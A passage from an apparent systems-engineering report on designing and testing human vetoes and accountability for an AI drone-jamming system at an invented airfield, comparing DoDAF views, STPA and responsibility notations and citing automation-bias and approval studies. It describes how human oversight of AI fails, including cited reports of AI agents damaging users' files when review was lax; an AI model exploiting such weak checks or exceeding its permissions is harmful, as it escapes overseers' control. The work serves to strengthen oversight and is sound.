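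The same approach works when two people must agree. Suppose jamming could disrupt aircraft radios, and the base requires consent from both the duty officer and an air traffic controller. Each consent can have its own row, with one decider and one accountable post, and jamming starts only if both people consent. If the controller works for a civilian authority, the accountable post for that row would be in that authority, because the base commander can't answer for another organisation's staff.

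A traceability matrix works less well when a group discusses and makes a decision together. DoDAF allows organisations as performers, so the architect can enter the group as the decider and its chair as the accountable post. But the chair may have voted against the decision, and giving each member a separate row would suggest that each made a separate choice. In an allied headquarters, officers from two countries might have to agree, with neither able to answer for the other's government.

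The second rule should allow exceptions for such cases. The architect can enter two accountable posts and record the reason, and the check can keep listing the row as an exception so that someone reviews it periodically. A graph that links several people to one outcome can show shared responsibility better than a table can. The default should still be one post, because people also write "the supplier and the base are jointly accountable" when they haven't discussed who is accountable.

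The rule is also easier to defend if everyone understands that the holder of the accountable post isn't necessarily the only person at fault, or at fault at all. If the base commander answers for D1, investigators can still find that the engineer should have asked before choosing a number. A commander who expects to take all the blame has a strong reason to refuse to sign the row, and the architect may then be tempted to enter a more junior post whose holder can't refuse.

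## Placing human vetoes and testing whether they can work

In the coded matrix, the duty officer has a D for starting the jammer, whether the officer has ten minutes to think or no time at all. Two DoDAF views that deal with time can show the difference. OV-6b shows the states an activity can be in and what moves it between them, and OV-6c follows one scenario from start to finish.

Neither view marks veto points, the steps at which a named post can use a veto, so the architect has to add a symbol for them. Approval steps also count as veto points, because an officer who refuses to approve jamming prevents it, even though the matrix codes that officer as the decider.

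### Marking a veto point

In OV-6b, arrows connect the states. According to the DOW Deputy Chief Information Officer's *OV-6b*, each arrow specifies an event and an action. At the airfield, the state that matters could be called "jamming recommended", and it needs three arrows leading out of it:

- If the officer approves, the jammer starts.
- If the officer refuses, the software goes on tracking the drone.
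- If nobody answers in time, the software follows a default.

An architect who assumes the officer is always attentive may forget to draw the last arrow, which shows what happens if the officer doesn't respond. The diagram's official uses include finding "dead ends or missing conditions", and a recommendation that waits forever for a response is a dead end. Architects can also convert the diagram into written rules without losing meaning, so they can record the default in OV-6a as a rule with an author and a date, like the others.

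OV-6c shows messages between participants in the order they happen. The DOW Deputy Chief Information Officer's *OV-6c* presents it as a way to check that each activity has the information it needs at the right time, and allows any notation that can show timing and sequence. Different scenarios can have separate diagrams. A diagram of a single drone on a quiet day is the easiest to draw but the least useful, so the architect should add one with two drones and one in which nobody answers. The view's official uses include test scenarios, and the base can also rehearse from the diagrams.

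SV-10b and SV-10c do the same for systems. The DOW Deputy Chief Information Officer says of these models that knowing whether a message calls for a response can be crucial. The arrow from planner to officer could look the same whether the planner then waits for approval or starts a countdown, so the architect should label the arrow with the event and its timing, as SV-10c allows.

Each veto point needs five entries beside it.

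| Entry | Starting the jammer, as the airfield works now |
|---|---|
| Post | Duty officer |
| Time available | 40 seconds, worked out below |
| Information shown | A summary and a recommendation, without the score or a picture |
| Action possible | Approve or refuse |
| If nobody answers | The jammer stays off |

### The airfield's 90 seconds

Suppose a drone reaches the runway 90 seconds after the detector picks it up. The software takes 25 seconds to produce a recommendation, the alert takes 10 to get the duty officer's attention, and the jammer takes 15 to cut the drone's radio link. That leaves the officer 40 seconds to assess the recommendation and decide whether to veto it.

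A review takes 30 seconds. The officer spends 15 reading the summary and 15 checking it against something else and choosing. If each drone needs its own approval, the officer can check one alert but not two at once.

| Seconds after detection | One drone | Two drones at once |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | The officer starts the review | The officer starts the first review |
| 65 | The officer answers | The officer answers and starts the second review |
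| 75 | Last useful moment to answer | Last useful moment to answer either alert |
| 80 | The jammer takes effect | The jammer takes effect on the first drone |
| 90 | – | The second drone reaches the runway |
| 95 | – | The officer answers the second alert |

The officer can deal with both if the second alert comes at least 20 seconds after the first. If the airfield's 20 recommendations a day came at random times, two would arrive less than 20 seconds apart about once every 11 days. That rate is not very reassuring, because an attacker can launch two drones together.

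The timings also show a gap in D5, the base commander's rule for jamming without approval. The rule applies only when three or more high-scoring tracks are near the runway, so two drones at once overload the officer without triggering it. Nobody could have found this gap from the register or the coded matrix, because neither contains times.

The base needs another 20 seconds to fit in two reviews. The supplier could make the software 20 seconds faster, or the base could detect drones 400 metres further out. But a faster drone would use up the gain. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers the original 1,800 metres in 60 seconds, which leaves the officer only 10 seconds. The architect should write the assumed speed next to the 40 seconds, and use the software's time on a busy night, not its average. If the software takes 40 seconds instead of 25 when the sky is full of birds, even one review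 no longer fits.

*Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations*, a presentation by Couch and Miller (2025) of the US Air Force Institute of Technology, treats this as a conflict that designers can't remove. It uses "in the loop" to mean that a person observes the situation and works through it in parallel with the AI. A person can't be in the loop for a decision while AI speeds that same decision up. As a compromise, the presentation suggests that people supervise the lower-level steps and take a full part in the final one. By its definition, the duty officer is hardly in the loop, although the jammer can't start without the officer's approval.

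### Jamming by default or not

The airfield currently leaves the jammer off by default. The alternative is to start it when the 40 seconds run out unless the officer has refused.

| Situation | Jammer off by default | Jammer on by default |
|---|---|---|
| Two drones arrive together | One reaches the runway | The software jams the drone the officer had no time to review |
| Birds set off five alerts | The officer refuses one, and the rest lapse | The software jams for no reason and may disrupt the base's radios |
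| The console freezes | No jamming | Jamming that nobody can refuse |

Suppose 100 recommendations go unanswered and five of them are wrong. Leaving the jammer off by default lets 95 drones through, while turning it on by default causes five needless jammings. Jamming by default is therefore better unless a needless jamming does more than 19 times as much harm as a missed drone.

That ratio depends on how often the planner is right. On the typical day described earlier, it recommended jamming 20 times and at most ten drones were worth stopping, so at least half of its recommendations were wrong. At that rate, the software would jam needlessly at least once for every drone it stopped. Unanswered recommendations may also be wrong more often than average, because a flock of birds can produce a burst of alerts that overwhelms the officer. The base commander needs error rates for busy periods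 before choosing.

One reason to jam by default is that an officer can switch off a jammer but can't undo a collision. But the airfield's jammer runs until the duty officer stops it, and an officer who was too busy to veto the jamming may also be too busy to stop it. If the base adopts this default, the jammer should stop by itself after, say, 20 seconds unless someone renews the order.

Whichever default applies when nobody responds, somebody chose the result in advance. The default is therefore a delegated decision and needs its own row in the register, with the base commander listed as its holder.

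### NATO's six dimensions of human control

So far the entries for a veto point mostly concern time. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, sets out a fuller list of what a person needs, produced by NATO researchers. An exploratory team identified six dimensions of human control, each a matter of degree. A later group, HFM-330, built on them with a working description in which people have control if they can make "informed choices in sufficient time" to influence an AI system, either to bring about an effect they want or to prevent one they don't, immediately or in future.

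The dimensions translate into entries for a veto point and tests of it.

| Dimension | What to record | Test at the airfield |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | The options the post has, out of all those available | Can the officer choose "watch" when the planner recommends jamming? |
| Ability to affect the system | Each control and its effect | Does the jammer stay off after a refusal, and how quickly does it stop on command? |
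| Time to step in | Seconds available and seconds needed | Do nine officers in ten finish a review within 40 seconds? |
| Understanding of the situation | What the post can see, and how old it is | After a simulated alert, can the officer say where the drone is and which aircraft are nearby? |
| Understanding of the system | Scores, test results and current faults | Does the officer notice that a camera has failed? |
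| Ability to predict behaviour | The conditions under which software acts alone | Given ten situations, can the officer say which would trigger D5? |

HFM-330 also drafted sample requirements for each dimension. One requires a system to give a trained person "sufficient time" to understand the situation and the system's state, predict what the system will do, decide and act. The group put phrases like this in square brackets, and each project must replace them with something measurable, because no system can fail a requirement that keeps the original wording. At the airfield, the requirement could be "at least 30 seconds for each alert, with two alerts open", and the present design would fail it.

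The results shouldn't be added or averaged. An officer with excellent information but no time has no control, even with high scores on the other five dimensions. Improving one dimension can also worsen another, because anything added to the screen takes time to look at.

Boardman and McNeish accept that real-time control isn't always possible. An enemy may cut communications, the response may have to be too fast for a person to control, or there may be too many systems for anyone to supervise. People may then have to exercise control beforehand by setting limits on where, when and how the system can act. D5 is a rule of this kind, and its weakness is that its writer has to foresee the circumstances. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner's review of 21 proposed designs and five commercial AI agents, which found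 that permission set in advance may not suit a later context. This is a good reason to give D5 an end date.

*Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, the December 2025 final report of the NATO Science and Technology Organization's HFM-330 group, presents 17 approaches to human control, from technical design to training. The group found no universal solution, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*. The report treats control as a property of the whole arrangement of people, machines and organisations. A well-designed veto point could therefore still fail because of poor training or an order to trust the software, neither of which appears in OV-6b.

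### What the officer can catch

Suppose the base tests its officers in a simulator with 1,000 recommendations to jam, of which 50 are wrong. Officers who see live video catch 30 of the 50, while those who see only the summary catch five. For simplicity, assume that nobody refuses a correct recommendation.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations caught | Wrong recommendations approved | Share of all recommendations approved |
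|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| Officer with the summary | 5 | 45 | 99.5% |
| Officer with live video | 30 | 20 | 97% |
| Perfect reviewer | 50 | 0 | 95% |

For a manager who can fund only one improvement, adding a video link would help more than adding a second officer. If the second officer read the same summaries and caught a tenth of the 45 errors that the first officer missed, the total caught would rise from five to nine or ten, which is less than a third of the number caught with video. Even a tenth is optimistic. The five errors that the first officer caught were presumably visible in the summary, such as a drone described as both approaching and moving away. If the classifier has mistaken a balloon for a drone, both officers will read "hostile drone" in the summary. The second officer would mostly catch errors that the first had missed through haste.

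Two experiments on AI reviewers illustrate the point, though neither tested people. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model checked drafts about company finances and could look up lines in the companies' official filings. It caught none of the defective drafts with no look-ups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system found 71 and all the systems together found 93, so extra reviewers can help a lot when they notice different errors. But the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

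A second officer would therefore be more useful with a different source of information, such as the radar picture or a telephone line to the control tower. If that officer caught 60 per cent of the 20 errors left after the video check, the total caught would reach 42.

However, checking the video takes half of the 30-second review, so an officer who skipped it could read two summaries within the 40 seconds. When two alerts arrive together, the officer will be tempted to skip the video, which would cut the share of errors caught from 60 per cent to 10 per cent. The diagram for two drones should show which check the officer is supposed to drop.

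Better information can make human review faster as well as more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt cases met legal requirements. With an AI assistant that cited the source documents, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and their time per requirement fell by over 25 per cent. Linking each summary to the relevant seconds of video might have a similar effect, although the duty officer has much less time than someone reading a court file.

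### Experiments on people who check AI

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice and overlook evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, and that of inexperienced radiologists from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

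Newer results vary widely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the result closest to the airfield setting. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After answering, they usually received advice presented as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

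In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Kahn and colleagues put the rates at about 8 and 18 per cent when they counted only trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for other differences between the groups. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. If officers at the airfield refused correct recommendations anywhere near that often, review would lose far more drones than the simulator example assumes.

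The cadets also changed their answers more often when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5 per cent of trials) than when they read that it was still being tested (4.6 per cent). This supports putting the classifier's test results on the duty officer's screen. The experiment could not measure how people behave when software fails to raise an alert, as happened with the drone that scored 0.29.

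In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after at least two weeks, with AI advice. To test time pressure, they set a time limit for half of the images. The AI improved results overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases the experts abandoned a correct first estimate for a wrong AI suggestion. The time limit didn't make this more frequent, but it did make the experts rely more on the AI, and their errors were larger. Some earlier studies had found that time pressure increased reliance on automation, while others had found that it reduced it.

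Some experiments found much higher error rates. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one dealt with all four. Ninety per cent of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that they caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so people may not share the blind spot for omissions that Litvak found in AI reviewers. But the doctors could check each draft against the patient's message, while the duty officer has nothing to check the summary against.

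In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when the AI's label was wrong, tutors made wrong decisions 66 per cent of the time and people without a tutoring background did so 75.5 per cent of the time. A control group without AI did significantly better on the same questions.

Part of the gap between 4 per cent and 75 per cent comes from what the researchers counted. The low figures, from the cadets and pathologists, cover people who gave their own answer and then abandoned it. The high figures cover everyone who went wrong when the AI was wrong, whether or not they had formed an opinion first. The duty officer sees the recommendation before forming an opinion, so the high figures are probably the better guide. If there is time, the base could show the officer the picture and ask "drone or not?" before revealing the planner's recommendation.

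There is also evidence that automation bias is weaker in real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. The effect was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs, and several of the studies that found it had used online workers with little reason to care about the answer. A duty officer guarding an airfield has strong reason to care. The doctors presumably did too, although their study was also a simulation.

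The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes another finding relevant to the "action possible" entry. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if correcting it took extra effort. A console that lets the officer approve with one press but requires a typed reason to refuse therefore biases the officer towards approval.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points in one experiment and made people about 16 points less likely to withhold judgment. Higher stakes didn't noticeably change either effect. The airfield's console has no "not sure" option. Adding one would mean drawing another arrow in OV-6b, perhaps to a call to the base commander, which would have to fit into the 40 seconds.

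### How often people approve what AI agents propose

Software developers now approve many AI actions, and their habits are the best available evidence on routine approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 93 per cent. Yet users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code submitted for approval. People may read plans more carefully than commands, or plans may need changing more often.

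Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the request came early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most manual approvals with an automated check. The testers also had less to lose than most developers because they weren't working on their own projects, but the decline during a session is hard to explain by low stakes alone.

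It also fits a hypothesis in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) that developers review each request less closely as the number of requests grows. The duty officer sees about 20 recommendations a day, far fewer than some developers see in a session, so fatigue from repeated reviews may matter less at the airfield than lack of time.

People may not notice their own inattention, so a base shouldn't rely on asking its officers whether they check the recommendations. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7 per cent of the software practitioners surveyed believed that they read permission requests carefully. These practitioners weren't Anthropic's testers, so this figure doesn't contradict the one for the testers.

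The wording of a request matters as well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files, and inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files (some reports involved both). "Start jammer, north sector" also gives a command without its effect. If the request added "may cut radio contact with the aircraft now landing", the officer would then know what approval could lead to.

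People who approve most requests may still be supervising the system closely. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. They can do this because most programming work allows time to step in later. The duty officer can also stop the jammer after it starts, but can't stop a drone that has already reached the runway.

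The approval rate is also a poor measure of review quality unless we know how often the planner is wrong. In the simulator example, officers with live video approved 97 per cent of recommendations, the same rate as Claude Code's users, and still caught 30 of the 50 errors. On the airfield's typical day, when at least half of the recommendations are wrong, an officer who approved 97 per cent would catch at most 6 per cent of the errors.

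Planting known errors, as Anthropic did, gives a more direct measure. The base could put 20 wrong recommendations among correct ones in a simulator. If officers check as well as those with live video, they should catch about 12 of the errors. If they rely on the summary, they should catch about two. Some of the errors should come in pairs, and some near the end of a shift.

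## Notations designed to show control and responsibility

The airfield's architect now maintains a register, a coded matrix and several DoDAF views, most of which needed additions before they showed who decides. Four other approaches are designed to show control or responsibility, so they may need fewer additions. An architect can include any of them in a DoDAF description as a fit-for-purpose view.

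D3, the decision to start the jammer, is a good test for all four notations for two reasons. D5, the base commander's rule for automatic jamming, passes the decision from the duty officer to the planner, and the filter can prevent the decision from arising.

### Layered nodes and authorised power

*Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (Gillespie, 2022) starts from the requirement that an enquiry must be able to trace every decision and action to "an identifiable person, or role-holder" in the organisation that uses or supplies the system. This requirement is based on legal thinking about self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. At the airfield, the engineer who set the filter's threshold works for a supplier, so the requirement covers that engineer too.

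To meet the requirement, Gillespie uses 4D/RCS, a reference architecture for unmanned vehicles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It divides a system into layers of nodes, and each node reports to only one node in the layer above. A node can be a person, a program or a mixture of the two. Each node has five parts, which the diagrams label with their initials.

| Part | What it does | The planner at D3 |
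|---|---|---|
| Sensory processing (SP) | Interprets incoming data and reports it upwards | Receives the tracks that passed the filter |
| Knowledge database (KD) | Stores information for all nodes at the same level | Holds a map of the runway |
| World model (WM) | Represents the situation and predicts the results of possible actions | Predicts that the drone will arrive in 65 seconds |
| Value judgement (VJ) | Ranks the options against the node's criteria for success | Ranks jamming above watching and ignoring |
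| Behaviour generator (BG) | Checks that the node may take the chosen action, then acts | Finds that it may not start the jammer, and refers the matter to the duty officer |

Value judgement and the behaviour generator are separate so that reaching a decision doesn't automatically lead to action. The planner can conclude that jamming is the best option without having permission to jam. Gillespie calls this permission "authorised power", the range of actions a node may take without referring to the node above. The node may not do anything outside that range. It works like this:

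1. The node receives a task and criteria for success, and checks that the task is within its authorised power.
2. It predicts the results of several plans and ranks them.
3. It checks the best plan against its authorised power, and moves on to the next if the plan is outside it.
4. If it may not carry out any of them, it switches to a fail-safe plan and informs the node above, which goes through the same steps.

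A problem that no program has permission to settle therefore eventually reaches the person at the top.

This suits D3 well. The planner's authorised power normally covers only recommendations, and D5 extends it to starting the jammer under the commander's conditions. The architect can record both arrangements as limits on one node, whereas the coded matrix needed two rows.

Gillespie also recommends keeping machine learning out of the behaviour generator, so that a learning program can suggest actions but can't change the limits on them. The supplier could then retrain the classifier every week without giving it the power to jam. But D5 applies when three tracks score at least 0.9, and retraining could change which tracks reach that score. The planner would then jam in different situations even though the wording of its authorised power hadn't changed. The limit should therefore specify a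 classifier version as well as a score.

The filter is harder to represent. Nodes check their authorised power before they act, but an architect would naturally treat the filter as part of sensory processing, where dropping a track doesn't count as an action and so wouldn't trigger the check. The architect can avoid this by making the filter a separate node with the authorised power to "drop tracks that score under 0.3" and recording who granted that power. Gillespie lets the person at the top inspect information from any level, but accepts that nobody could query every decision.

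He also acknowledges that whoever specifies what a node must refer upwards takes on responsibility for safety. At the higher levels, the limits depend on what is "reasonable", which engineers can't define without help from lawyers and social scientists. A strict hierarchy doesn't suit every organisation. For example, if jamming needed a civilian air traffic controller's consent, the controller would not report to anyone at the base.

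Gillespie works through two other examples on paper, a planetary rover and a robot that cares for an elderly person at home. In the home-care example, the elderly person is the team leader, at the top of the hierarchy. The robot may offer medicine but can't force the person to take it, and repeated refusals can trigger a request for outside medical judgment. This protects the person's right to refuse, but that person may know little about how the system works. An enquiry that followed the hierarchy upwards could end with someone who had no realistic way to prevent the harm.

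### Control structures in STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding out how a system could cause harm, including when every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas, in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), divide it into four steps. The analyst:

1. defines the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them;
2. draws a control structure;
3. lists the ways in which each command could be unsafe;
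4. works out what could cause those unsafe commands.

In a control structure, boxes stand for controllers and the processes they control. Downward arrows are commands, which Leveson and Thomas call control actions, and upward arrows are feedback. Horizontal arrows can show other communication. A box's vertical position shows its authority, so each controller has authority over whatever is directly below it.

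Every controller also has a "process model", its picture of what it is controlling. For a person, this is a mental model. The analyst uses it to work out what feedback the controller needs. For example, a unit that pulses an aircraft's brakes during a skid has to know that the aircraft is skidding, so it needs the wheel speeds. The same reasoning produces this table for the airfield:

| Controller | Command | What the controller needs to know | Feedback it gets |
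|---|---|---|---|
| Base commander | Allow jamming without approval | How often the planner is wrong | None on record |
| Engineer | Set the filter's threshold | How many real drones the filter drops | None from the airfield |
| Duty officer | Start jamming | Whether the object is a hostile drone | A summary and a recommendation |
| Planner, under D5 | Start jamming | Whether the commander's conditions hold | Scores and positions |

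Two of the four get no feedback on what they need to know. Leveson and Thomas point out that drawing the structure can alone expose this kind of flaw. An architect could find the gap in the engineer's row before a drone gets through.

Next, the analyst considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe, and describes the circumstances for each. For D3, they could be:

- **Not giving the command:** the officer doesn't start the jammer when a hostile drone is approaching the runway.
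- **Giving it:** the officer jams a flock of birds while an aircraft is using its radio to land.
- **Giving it at the wrong time:** the officer starts the jammer more than 75 seconds after detection, which is too late.
- **Giving it for the wrong length of time:** the jamming ends while the drone is still a threat, or continues after it has gone.

The analyst then looks for reasons the officer might fail to start the jammer. The officer might be distracted, or might have a picture of the sky that contains no drone. The analyst can trace the second cause back through the missing summary to the filter. STPA therefore lets the analyst connect D3 to the drone that scored 0.29, which the D3 row of the coded matrix did not.

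Leveson and Thomas write that a control structure also "does not assume obedience". An arrow from the officer to the jammer means the design includes a way to send a command, but the analyst still has to ask whether the jammer will respond. This question is a useful check on nominal human control, such as a stop button that might not work.

The diagram can also distinguish advice from commands. The planner's recommendation counts as feedback because it may prompt the officer to act, but the planner has no authority over the officer. If the supplier made jamming start automatically after ten seconds, the diagram would show a downward arrow from the planner to the jammer and another from the officer to the jammer, labelled "cancel jamming".

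Leveson and Thomas tell beginners that mistakes about who controls whom usually make little difference, because a later step will find the same dangerous scenarios. This is reasonable for finding hazards, but confusing the planner's advice with a command would give the wrong answer about who decided. Leveson and Thomas also advise beginning with broad groups, which creates a similar problem. They combine two or three pilots into a "flight crew", which keeps the drawing simple, but an investigator may need to know which pilot gave the order.

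The diagram represents authority by height but has no way to show where that authority comes from, so the engineer's arrow to the filter looks as legitimate as the commander's arrow to the duty officer. The diagram also does not show who must answer for the result.

The analysis can also become very large. The number of potentially unsafe commands grows quickly as a system becomes more complex, according to a 2026 article in *INSIGHT*, the magazine of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE). Checking four ways that each of the airfield's five decisions could be unsafe gives at least 20 cases, and a programme with 300 decisions would have at least 1,200.

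The same INCOSE article discusses what happens when controllers have different pictures of the situation. In a friendly-fire incident near Kandahar in 2001, someone replaced the battery in a GPS unit holding the coordinates of a Taliban target. The unit reset and replaced the target's coordinates with its own position. No part had broken, but the unit was no longer in the mode the attack required.

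The article proposes that all parts of a system share an explicit record of the current scenario, and switch to a safe mode if they can't determine which scenario applies. The airfield could use this for D5. If the rule expired at midnight but remained in the planner's settings, the officer would expect to approve each use of the jammer, but the planner could still start it without approval. A line on the console showing whether D5 is active would help the officer notice the mismatch.

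### Responsibility modelling

A control structure can show the base commander giving orders, but the commander may also be held responsible for something nobody ordered. Responsibility modelling makes responsibilities the main items in the diagram. *Responsibility Modelling* (Lock, Sommerville and Storer) links each responsibility to the agents that carry it out and the resources they use. Agents can be people, organisations or technical systems.

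In *Models for Responsibility Assignment*, Sommerville uses a simpler model of who is responsible for what to find three kinds of problem: responsibilities that nobody has, responsibilities that the wrong agent has, and agents with too many responsibilities. An architect can apply this to the airfield by listing the responsibilities, linking each to an agent and its resources, and asking what happens if the agent or the resources are missing.

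For D3, the responsibility is "decide whether to jam", the agent is the duty officer, and the resources include the summary, the recommendation and 40 seconds. The airfield's known weaknesses fit all three kinds of problem. Nobody is responsible for choosing the threshold (D1), making the officer responsible for judging tracks hostile (D2) would be a misassignment, and two drones at once overload the officer.

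Sommerville, Storer and Lock (2009), in *Responsibility Modelling for Civil Emergency Planning*, applied the method to a flood and suggested that it could add to written contingency plans. Those plans resemble the base's standing orders, so the method may suit a base too. But Simpson (2017), in a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, argued that informal models of organisations lack the rigour that software design and automated analysis require, and developed a formal version of responsibility modelling. An architect who wants a computer to check the diagram, as with the coded matrix, would need a similarly rigorous notation.

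"Responsible" can still mean several things. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, break down the statement "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor can be an AI-based system, a person or an institution. The occurrence can be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence, and a star marks decisions, actions and omissions by AI. Labelled arrows between them show four kinds of responsibility:

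- **Causal responsibility** means that the actor was a cause of what happened, though not necessarily the only or main one.
- **Role responsibility** covers the tasks and the moral or legal duties that come with a position.
- **Legal liability** means that the actor can face punishment or have to pay compensation.
- **Moral responsibility** covers both being the author of what happened and deserving blame for it.

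AI systems can be causes and have tasks, but Porter and colleagues assume that they can't have duties, legal liability or moral responsibility.

To use the notation, an analyst chooses the outcome to explain and draws the events that led to it. The analyst then adds causal responsibility, roles, legal liability and moral responsibility, in that order. The order matters because being a cause is necessary but not sufficient for liability or moral responsibility.

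Suppose the drone that scored 0.29 damages a parked aircraft. The occurrence to examine at D3 is the duty officer's failure to start the jammer, but the analyst also has to include the engineer and the base commander.

| Kind of responsibility | Duty officer | Engineer | Base commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Probably: jamming would have stopped the drone | Yes: the engineer set the threshold | Probably: the commander accepted the system without asking about the threshold |
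| Role | Approve or refuse jamming | Configure the software | Defend the airfield |
| Legal liability for negligence | Unlikely, without a breach of duty | Depends on what duty the engineer owed the base | Needs advice on military law |
| Moral | No: the officer had no warning | Probably, if the engineer could have foreseen missed drones | Depends on whether the commander could reasonably have found out |

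The officer's column is the most useful. Porter and colleagues hold a person morally responsible only if the person could have chosen differently and did not act in ignorance. The officer meets neither condition, because the filter had removed the drone. An investigator can therefore accept that the officer's inaction was one cause of the damage without blaming the officer.

The notation can also help before an accident. Porter and colleagues give criteria for a fair role, including that its description is clear, that the person can realistically do the job, and that the role doesn't conflict with the person's other duties. The duty "Review every recommendation to jam" fails the second criterion when two drones arrive together.

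Whom the diagram shows as responsible depends on which events the analyst includes. In an example from Porter and colleagues, an uncrewed ship loses its connection to a remote operator and switches to autonomous control. Salt on badly maintained camera lenses helps prevent the software from identifying another vessel in time, and the collision kills several of that vessel's crew. The operator couldn't send a command, so they bear no moral responsibility for failing to send one. But the analyst can ask whether the operator could have raised an alarm to warn the other crew. If the analyst adds that event to the diagram, the operator's responsibility is again in question.

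The example is fictitious. To keep the diagrams readable, Porter and colleagues leave out regulators and many possible legal claims. They also replace some causal labels with role labels to save space, so a single diagram might not show both. Their legal categories come mainly from common law and omit public law, which governs public bodies such as defence ministries, so a ministry would need a lawyer to adapt the categories.

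Porter and colleagues use "AI-enabled" to mean based on machine learning, so the filter at the airfield, an ordinary line of code, has no symbol of its own. The architect should add one. They also suggest naming an institution at first if it is unclear which of its members decided. An investigator can start with "the supplier", but the finished diagram should name a post instead.

### Task and oversight layers

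The template in *Keeping an Eye on AI* is a form rather than a set of symbols. It divides a system into a task layer, where people and AI do the work, and an oversight layer, where people watch that work and intervene. Each layer has headings for the task, the technology, the people and the organisation. The same person can appear in both layers. At D3, for example, the duty officer uses the planner to defend the airfield and oversees the planner by refusing its bad recommendations.

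To fill in the template, an organisation decides which kinds of oversight are relevant and which it is responsible for. It then completes the headings and describes how overseers monitor the system, assess risks, decide what to do and intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes real-time oversight of individual outputs, systemic oversight of patterns over a longer period, and compliance oversight of legal and contractual duties. At the airfield, they might look like this:

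| Kind of oversight | Post | What to monitor | Possible intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Duty officer | Each recommendation to jam | Approve or refuse |
| Systemic | None on record | Discarded tracks and error rates | Change the threshold or retrain the classifier |
| Compliance | None on record | Whether anyone has used D5 outside its conditions | Suspend D5 |

Spotting the filter's mistakes, such as the drone that scored 0.29, is a job for systemic oversight, so giving the duty officer more time or training would not fill this gap in oversight.

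*Keeping an Eye on AI* also sets conditions for effective oversight. Overseers need to have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority and skill to intervene, and a feasible way to do so. At D3, the duty officer has the authority to intervene but lacks the right information.

The researchers tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This is a useful result, but co-authors with expertise in those fields filled in the examples. The trials didn't test whether an outsider could use the completed forms to find out who made a decision.

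A completed form can also be vague. The hiring example sets no threshold for intervening, and overseers decide according to their training, duties and "own discretion". In the air traffic example, the entry for how real-time oversight is organised is only "As above", though the same form lists unclear responsibilities between controllers and supervisors as a risk.

The instructions let users leave out parts that aren't relevant to them and focus on what they can directly influence. The supplier could reasonably describe how the filter works and leave the base to describe oversight, and the base could describe only what happens at the officer's console. Neither form would then show who should choose the threshold. The supplier and the base should complete one form together, and the base commander should sign it.

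### Which notations to combine

The scores below show how well each notation can record answers to the six test questions, based on D3 and the decisions that affect it. A notation scores 2 if it has a clear place for the answer, 1 if it shows part of the answer or needs an addition, and 0 if it has no place for the answer. "Responsibility notation" means the version by Porter and colleagues. The scores are judgments from one invented example, so a different system could produce different scores.

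| Question | 4D/RCS | STPA | Responsibility notation | Oversight template | Coded matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is decided? | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
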